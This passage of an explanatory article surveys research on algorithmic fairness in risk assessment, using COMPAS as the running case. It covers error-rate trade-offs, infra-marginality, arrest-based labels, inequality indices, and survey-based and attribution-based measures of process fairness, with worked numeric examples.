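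They derived a formula for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. If the base rates differ by Δ and each measure may differ by up to γ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that satisfy the conditions is 4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ². In the COMPAS data, where the base rates differ by 13 points, a tolerance of 5 points allows 95% of the pairs, although many of those pairs describe useless classifiers.

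Predictive parity is harder to accommodate, but tolerating small differences helps there too. In the worked example, if the PPV is 0.68 for black defendants and 0.62 for white defendants, and the false negative rates are 0.38 and 0.32, then the false positive rates are 0.32 and 0.27. This replaces a gap of 16 points with three gaps of 5 or 6 points.

Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, testing whether some selection of people could nearly equalize both error rates and PPV without lowering overall PPV. They often found one at every selection size they tried. They found none for a Ukrainian school test with base rates of 4% for female and 11% for male students, or for a German test with base rates of 27% in rural areas and 9% in cities. The search used the true outcomes, so it proved that fair selections existed but not that a model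 could find them from people's features. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a usable method by adjusting a finished model's outputs to reduce violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance.

Part of a measured gap may also be noise. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that models trained for the same task had very different error rates for each group. Combining many models left a false positive gap of only 1.8 to 3 points on COMPAS. By Chouldechova's identity, the combined model must still have a gap in PPV or false negative rates if base rates differ.

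### One threshold, two error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that equal error rates are not a good aim, whereas the impossibility results treat them as one good aim among several. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

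In the following example, the court knows everyone's true risk and applies that rule to two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with 20% risk (released) | 50 | 80 |
| People with 60% risk (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Would not reoffend, but detained | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats equally risky people identically, yet group A's false positive rate is three times group B's. To equalize the rates, the court would have to either release about 33 of A's 50 high-risk members while still detaining everyone in B with the same risk, or detain 20 low-risk members of B whom it would have released had they belonged to A. This problem is called infra-marginality. Discrimination shows in the treatment of people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also counts people far from it and so depends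 on how risk is distributed within the group.

The rate can improve for bad reasons. If police arrested another 100 low-risk people from group A, its false positive rate would fall from 33% to 14%, although nobody in the group would be better off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Starting from a common threshold of 25% risk, they found that the optimal thresholds for equalizing false positive rates were 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text reverses the two figures, but they go on to describe white defendants being detained too readily, which fits only this order.) They argued that this could harm both communities. Courts would detain some low-risk white defendants, and if most violence happens within communities, releasing high-risk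 black defendants would mainly harm black neighbourhoods.

Hardt and his co-authors argued that an equal-error rule encourages developers to collect better data on the group that suffers more mistakes. The Broward County data do not support this. The model ranked defendants by risk slightly more accurately among black defendants than among white defendants, even though black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel could also equalize the rates by discarding information about black defendants until the model ranked them barely better than chance.

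A better defence considers the people harmed by the mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that people in the negative class of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. Chouldechova calculated that if a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, the false positive rates ProPublica reported would mean that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants served 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants.

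Error rates can also expose discrimination that a common threshold hides. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves described a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank can have calibrated scores and apply one threshold to everyone, yet still turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. Comparing false negative rates would reveal this, but the remedy is to use the missing information, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish this bank from the court in the example. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to investigate a system, but a much weaker reason to train it until the rates match, as the MPI-SWS method does.

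### Rearrest is not reoffending

Both sides of this dispute need to know who actually belongs to the positive class. Zafar and colleagues treated the outcomes in the COMPAS data as ground truth. But those outcomes are arrests, and police do not arrest every offender, and the share they arrest differs between groups.

Suppose 40 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100, and police catch 36 of them in the first group and 24 in the second. Measured against arrests, a classifier that flags exactly the 40 reoffenders in each group would appear to have a false positive rate of 6% in the first group (4 of 64) and 21% in the second (16 of 76), so an auditor would find disparate mistreatment. A classifier that predicted arrests perfectly would pass every error-rate test, but it would flag 50% more people in the more heavily policed group even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

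Corbett-Davies and Goel accepted that the problem affects risk scores as much as error rates. They suggested predicting violent crime, for which arrest records are thought to be less biased than for minor drug offences, but said there was no easy solution.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The base rates of 52% and 39% are therefore probably too high. The identity holds for any base rates, but corrected data would change the gap it requires.

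Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), argued that such errors and measurement biases make pretrial risk data a poor fit for benchmarking fairness methods. The mlr3 manual also discourages using COMPAS to test new algorithms or measures, because the prediction task has little connection to the ones courts face. Pfisterer and colleagues nevertheless include the dataset in their package to raise awareness of the problem. Researchers find it hard to stop using COMPAS because they need to compare new methods with old results. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for example, acknowledged the criticism but used COMPAS because the earlier method it improved on had used it. The COMPAS experiments in the MPI-SWS work remain evidence that the constraints can change error rates in a dataset, but they provide little evidence about whether a court should use those constraints.

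### What the definition leaves out

At FAT* 2019, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi made a broader objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argued that computer scientists define fairness for software alone, while the people affected experience a whole system of software, officials and institutions. Two of the five "traps" they described are modeling too little of that system and assuming that a formula can settle the meaning of fairness, even though people contest that meaning and it depends on context and procedure.

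In pretrial detention, software can have equal false positive rates across groups while judges' decisions do not. Suppose the software wrongly flags 30% of the harmless defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow 90% of its flags for one group and 60% for the other, they wrongly detain 27% and 18% of those harmless defendants. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) made a related point about the COMPAS dispute, that each side's definition of fairness served a particular stakeholder's interests and all the arguments considered the system at one level of abstraction.

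Zafar and colleagues gave context some role by asking users to choose an error rate based on whom a mistake hurts. But users make that choice before training, and it applies only to the classifier's output. An auditor could partly meet the objection by measuring error rates in the judges' final decisions. This would not settle who should decide which errors matter, or whether a court should use risk scores at all.

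### Preferences in place of parity

The group soon questioned parity for a different reason, which was that it can make everyone worse off. In their NeurIPS paper, Zafar and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the economics of fair division. Write B_z(θ) for the share of group z that receives the good outcome from classifier θ. Under "preferred treatment", each group may have its own classifier, provided that no group would do better with another group's:

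B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for all groups z and z′

Under "preferred impact", every group must do at least as well as it would under a classifier θ′ that gives all groups equal outcomes:

B_z(θ) ≥ B_z(θ′) for all groups z

Suppose a lender can approve either 40% of men and 40% of women, or 45% of men and 60% of women. The second option fails a parity test but leaves both groups better off.

Both conditions have gaps. A single classifier applied to everyone always satisfies preferred treatment, so the bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood would pass. Preferred impact depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a parity classifier that approves 10% of each group, a lender can satisfy the condition by approving only 10% of each group. Zafar and colleagues noted that individuals may not want what benefits their group, and that parity is the right goal in some settings.

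Later theorists studied individual preferences. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) described the MPI-SWS paper as conceptually the closest work to its own, but applied the no-envy condition to individuals. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) allowed departures from parity, or from similar treatment of similar people, when the people affected prefer them.

### Measuring unfairness as inequality

At KDD in 2018, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, asked how to compare two classifiers that both fail a fairness test. They gave each person a benefit, b = ŷ − y + 1, with 1 as the desirable class and 0 as the undesirable one. A correct decision is worth 1, an undeserved good outcome 2 and an undeserved bad outcome 0. They then measured how unequal the benefits are with the generalized entropy index, which economists use for incomes:

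E(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ[(b_i/μ)^α − 1]

Here n is the number of people, μ is the average benefit, and α sets how much weight the index gives to different parts of the distribution. For four people with benefits 1, 1, 2 and 0, the average is 1. With α = 2, the index is (1/8) × (0 + 0 + 3 − 1) = 0.25. If everyone received the same benefit, the index would be 0.

The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. If the first two people form one group and the last two another, both groups average 1, so the between-group part is zero and the full 0.25 comes from inequality within the second group. A group-level audit would show no inequality, although one person wrongly lost out and another gained undeservedly. Speicher and colleagues showed that reducing only the between-group part can increase the total. In their experiments on Adult and COMPAS, existing methods,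 including the MPI-SWS group's own disparate mistreatment constraints, could have this effect.

The index depends heavily on the choice of benefits. Adding 1 to each person's benefit in the example cuts it from 0.25 to 0.06 without changing any decision. The weighting by group size is also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier has false positive rates of 80% for one group and 60% for the other. The between-group index is 0.06 when the group with the higher rate contains 70% of the people concerned, and 0.04 when it contains 30%. Speicher and colleagues presented this weighting as an advantage over a simple difference in rates, but it means the same disadvantage counts for less when a minority suffers it.

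Toolkit developers adopted the index more directly than the group's error-rate definition. AIF360 implements the formula with α = 2 as the default and lets users supply their own benefits. Jurity, a library from the investment firm Fidelity, also includes the index, and Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* defines it with the same benefit function as the KDD paper. That function assumes that a positive prediction is good for the person. In a bail dataset where 1 means "will reoffend", it would give the highest benefit to defendants whom the software wrongly flags, so users must reverse the labels first.

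## Process fairness and the use of public opinion

A bail classifier could have equal error rates for black and white defendants and still use information that many people think a court should ignore, such as whether a defendant's friends have criminal records. The measures discussed so far don't detect this because they compare only decisions and outcomes. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed judging a classifier by its inputs as well. They surveyed lay people about each feature and defined a classifier's process fairness as the share of respondents who consider all its features fair to use.

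### Three ways to count the votes

Let U be everyone in the survey and U_f the people who call feature f fair. For a classifier with the feature set F:

process fairness(F) = |∩ U_f| / |U|, taking the intersection over all f in F

The numerator counts the people who accept every feature in the set. This basic version is called feature-apriori fairness, because people vote before they know what effect a feature has. In the other two versions, people know one effect of the feature when they vote. Under feature-accuracy fairness, a feature that makes the classifier more accurate gets the votes of those who would accept it for that reason. Under feature-disparity fairness, a feature that widens the gap between groups gets only the votes of those who would accept it anyway.

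Suppose ten people, numbered 1 to 10, vote on three features, each of which raises both accuracy and disparity. The table shows who calls each feature fair.

| Feature | In advance | If it raises accuracy | Even if it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–8 |
| Age | 1–5 | 1–7 | 1–3 |
| Neighbourhood | 4–8 | 4–8 | 7–8 |

These votes give three possible classifiers the following scores:

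| Features used | Apriori | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prior offences, age | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Half the voters accept age and half accept neighbourhood, but only voters 4 and 5 accept both. An extra feature can never raise the apriori score, so a classifier with no features, which makes the same prediction for everyone, gets a perfect 1.0. The measure also ignores how much weight the classifier gives each feature.

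For the 2016 paper, 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, voted on nine features in ProPublica's COMPAS data. These are the shares who called six of them fair:

| Feature | In advance | If more accurate | If it raises racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Charge description | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
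| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

### What the public's choice of features costs

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine features. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time, but its six features included age, gender and race, and only 12% of the workers accepted all six. A classifier that used only the number of prior offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% accepted it. With no features, accuracy was 55.6%. Choosing the most acceptable useful classifier over the most accurate one therefore reduced accuracy by five percentage points, while the covariance constraints reduced it by about one point on the same data.

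Two years later Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, collected judgments from 200 workers per feature and automated the choice. The developer sets a limit t on unfairness, which is one minus process fairness, and the algorithm looks for the best feature set S within it:

maximise accuracy(S)
subject to 1 − process fairness(S) ≤ t

Trying every set of features is easy with nine, but the New York stop-and-frisk data have 30, which makes over a billion sets. The team therefore used a fast approximation algorithm that relies on diminishing returns. Adding a feature to a large set loses fewer supporters than adding it to a small one, because some of the people who object to it have already objected to another feature in the set. Accuracy follows this pattern only roughly, so the algorithm's theoretical guarantees do not strictly apply.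 In tests, it still found sets close to the best possible.

The 2018 paper also had to change the definitions. Under the 2016 definitions, whether a feature "raised accuracy" depended on the other features in the set, so adding one feature could change which votes counted for another. The 2018 definitions compare each feature with a classifier that uses no features.

On COMPAS, a strict limit leaves prior offences as the only feature. As the limit loosens, the algorithm adds details of the charge and juvenile felonies, which improve accuracy little. At t = 0.55 it drops these and pairs prior offences with age, and accuracy rises sharply. Age is a strong predictor, but most people object to its use, so once it is included, adding other features can raise few further objections.

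The trade-off was even clearer for weapon predictions from the stop-and-frisk data. Workers approved of using suspicion of a violent crime more than "acting furtively", and they approved least of using traits such as race.

On both datasets, classifiers with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. This partly follows from how the measures are defined, since a classifier that uses no features treats everyone alike and scores perfectly on both. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that the features people approved of carried little information about race. They did not expect this to hold for all data.

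### Why people object to a feature

In the second 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked what lies behind these votes. They surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people whom a survey firm had recruited to match the US census. Respondents rated ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire on a seven-point scale of fairness. They also rated each on eight properties:

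- whether it is reliable
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether a person can choose to change it
- whether it causes people to breach bail
- whether using it can create a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
- whether membership of such a group can cause it

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% education and behaviour at school. More than half rated five of the ten features unfair, although the ten did not include race or gender. Under the 2016 definition, a tool that used all ten could score no higher than about 0.2 with these respondents, or 0.3 if neutral ratings count as approval.

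A single logistic regression used a person's ratings of a feature on eight properties to predict whether that person would call the feature fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the census-matched group. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time for the workers. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for whether the feature causes the outcome and 1.27 for reliability. The two properties concerning protected groups had no significant effect.

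Respondents disagreed most about cause and effect, including whether a feature could harm protected groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree about the facts. If so, better data could settle many of the disputes.

That conclusion is probably too hopeful. "Relevant for making this decision" is close in meaning to "fair to use for this decision", and people may call a feature irrelevant because they dislike it. The team ran a separate survey without the fairness question and got very similar property ratings, so asking about fairness hardly changed the answers. But this doesn't show whether respondents judge a feature's properties or its fairness first.

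The weak effect of harm to protected groups also seems inconsistent with the 2016 survey, in which support for using juvenile felonies fell from 74% to 61% when respondents were asked to assume that this would increase racial disparity. People may care about disparity when they are told about it but not try to predict it themselves.

### Whose votes count

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, first released as a preprint in 2020) is a follow-up paper on differences between respondents. Its revised version reports a December 2021 survey in which 329 Americans rated the fairness of eight features from the COMPAS data. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale, or about one point from end to end. Age, gender, race and education had no significant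 effect on the average. People of all political leanings ranked the features in nearly the same order.

The shared ranking is of limited help because process fairness depends on how many people approve of using a feature, not on its rank. With a fixed limit on unfairness, a conservative panel would let a developer use more features than a liberal panel would.

The respondents who had attended a bail hearing, about 15% of the total, rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower than other respondents did. This correlation doesn't show whether the hearing changed anyone's mind, but it supports the complaint that crowd workers are a poor substitute for the people a system affects.

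The first survey raises a further concern. Only 16 of its 100 workers were non-white, and three were black. Among the white workers, 87% said that using prior offences would still be fair if it made black people more likely to get a high-risk rating, compared with only 63% of the non-white workers. The sample is tiny, but prior offences were the feature that the "most fair" classifier relied on.

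Grgić-Hlača and colleagues answered that they did not claim Mechanical Turk workers were the right judges, and that their measures work with votes from any group, including experts. That is true, but someone must still choose the group, and the measures provide no way to do so.

### Later surveys

Surveys of this kind soon became common. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice. Michele Albach and James Wright extended the MPI-SWS work most directly in 2021, applying its questions about features to bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the pair found broadly consistent judgments across the six settings, and only 21 of 4,536 possible links between ratings and demographics were significant.

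In a 2019 KDD paper, Megha Srivastava, Andreas Krause and Hoda Heidari, a co-author of the inequality index paper, asked the public about definitions of fairness instead of features. They based each new comparison between algorithms on a participant's earlier answers, to find the definition that best fitted that person's choices. Demographic parity, the absence of disparate impact, was the best fit in both criminal risk and skin cancer prediction, even after they explained the more complicated alternatives.

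At FAT* 2020, Galen Harrison and colleagues had 502 Mechanical Turk workers compare pairs of bail models that each equalized a different property between racial groups. Workers tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, which gives some support to disparate mistreatment as a fairness criterion. But on each trade-off, a sizeable minority strongly preferred the other side.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still want parity under infra-marginality, where the groups' underlying data differ. Participants rated models for detecting cancer in two unnamed races. In one question, Race A had three times as much training data as Race B. A model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined models, with accuracies of 88% for both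 races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal results. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the combined model that kept the gap. This is strange because 88% for both would help Race B without hurting Race A. Participants may have anchored on the first numbers they saw, as Tong and colleagues suggest, or may have doubted that the better model was possible. The gap was also less clearly popular when the more accurate group had more training data, which suggests that people may accept a disparity more readily if they think the task is harder for one group. Only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the criteria for inclusion, and most of those 85 considered themselves knowledgeable about machine learning, so the sample does not represent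 the general public.

A survey of job seekers shows how much of procedure the MPI-SWS measures leave out by focusing on inputs. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to each make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who makes the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly reject, and which safeguards they offer. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a respondent would choose a system.

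| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The values applicants placed on the appeal, the opt-out and the audit each changed by less than five points between error rates of 10% and 30%. If applicants valued an appeal only as a way to correct errors, they should have valued it more when errors were common. Wang and colleagues see the result as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, though applicants may also trust appeals less when a system makes many mistakes. The study draws on older research in psychology and doesn't cite the MPI-SWS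 surveys. It supports their premise that outcomes aren't all that matters, but it did not test features.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original idea. They helped 18 people without AI training write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model, in sessions of about 95 minutes. The participants produced 47 criteria, of which 18 concerned procedure and specified how the model should use its features. Ten of these excluded features. For example, one participant ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant has a telephone. The other eight set rules about weight that people can't express by voting yes or no on each feature, such as that credit history must count more than anything else.

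### Can a survey decide what is fair?

A majority can be wrong about which features are fair to use. If 90% of respondents approved of using race, a classifier that used only race would score 0.9 for process fairness, but that score would not justify the classifier. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues called their survey descriptive and wrote that they did not consider people's shared reasoning "objectively true". But their selection method uses survey answers to limit what a classifier may use, which is a normative step. It is easier to defend using the answers to rule features out than to approve them, because widespread objection to a feature is a good reason to make a developer justify it, while widespread approval doesn't settle questions of law and minority rights.

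Opinions also change with information, as the 2016 votes on race and gender show. The accuracy and disparity measures account for this directly, which is better than asking people to guess the effects. Their weakness is that the questions didn't specify how much accuracy or disparity would change. Someone might accept the use of age if it raised accuracy by five points but reject it for half a point, and both would count as "more accurate".

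*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) objects that the measures are complex and time-consuming because judgments may evolve. This objection is weak for a system with few features. The survey for *Dimensions of Diversity* took respondents about five minutes, and paying all 363 of them £0.80 each came to about £290, so repeating it every year would be cheap. The number of questions grows with the number of features, not the number of combinations. The objection is much stronger for models with thousands of features, or for inputs such as images, because people can't meaningfully judge a single pixel.

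Belitz, Jiang and Bosch used statistics instead of surveys in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*. Their method selects features by accuracy minus a weighted penalty for unfairness, which they measured in six ways. This is cheaper than surveying people, but it doesn't capture objections such as privacy, as surveys can.

The most serious problem is that removing a feature can hurt the people its removal was meant to protect. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred application forms from asking about criminal records. At the affected companies, white applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar black applicants grew from 7% to 43% after the ban, apparently because employers used race to guess who had a record. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cited an earlier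 version of this study as evidence that people are bad at predicting the effects of using a feature.

Gender in risk assessment raises the same difficulty. Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender exaggerates women's risk. Yet only 26% of the workers in the 2016 survey called gender fair to use. The share rose to 55% if using gender improved accuracy, and to 61% among the women. The 2018 paper allows for further measures based on other effects, so researchers could ask people whether a feature is fair to use if leaving it out would harm a disadvantaged group. Neither survey behind the process fairness measures included that question.

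### Comparing explanations instead of votes

Some recent researchers measure procedural fairness without using public opinion. They use feature attribution, which measures how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction, and check whether these contributions differ between groups. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) introduced one such metric, GPF_FAE, on which scores near 1.0 are the fairest.

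*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) tested a linear model that gave the sensitive attribute no weight. The model scored at or near 1.0 on the procedural fairness metric, but its outcomes still differed between groups because the data were biased. Giving the attribute weight lowered the score even when this favoured the disadvantaged group, so the metric penalises deliberate correction in the same way as discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the metric's results also depend on the explanation technique.

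Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, built a similar comparison into training. They pointed out that two models can come equally close to equalized odds while using features quite differently across groups. Their method explains each person's prediction twice, once relative to the average member of each group with the same true class. It then scales the two explanations to a common size, and training penalises the distance between them. For a linear model, the contribution of feature j is

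θ_j (x_j − b_j)

where θ_j is the feature's weight, x_j the person's value and b_j the group average.

One difficulty with this measure is that, like an error rate, it partly reflects differences between the groups. Suppose a lender's score is savings plus income, and an applicant has 3 units of each. Creditworthy people in group A average 1 unit of savings and 2 of income, and those in group B average 2 and 1. The applicant's savings then contribute 2 and income 1 relative to group A, but savings contribute 1 and income 2 relative to group B. The two explanations differ although the lender applies the same formula to everyone.

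Explanation-based metrics measure whether a model's reasoning is consistent across groups, while process fairness, as Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues studied it in 2016, depends on whether people accept the information the model uses. A model that penalized everyone in the same way for their friends' criminal records could do well on explanation-based metrics but badly on process fairness. Conversely, the lender in the example might win nearly every vote and still show an explanation gap. However, attributions show how much each feature counts, which the votes do not, so an auditor could use them to check rules like those that Luo's participants wrote about credit history.
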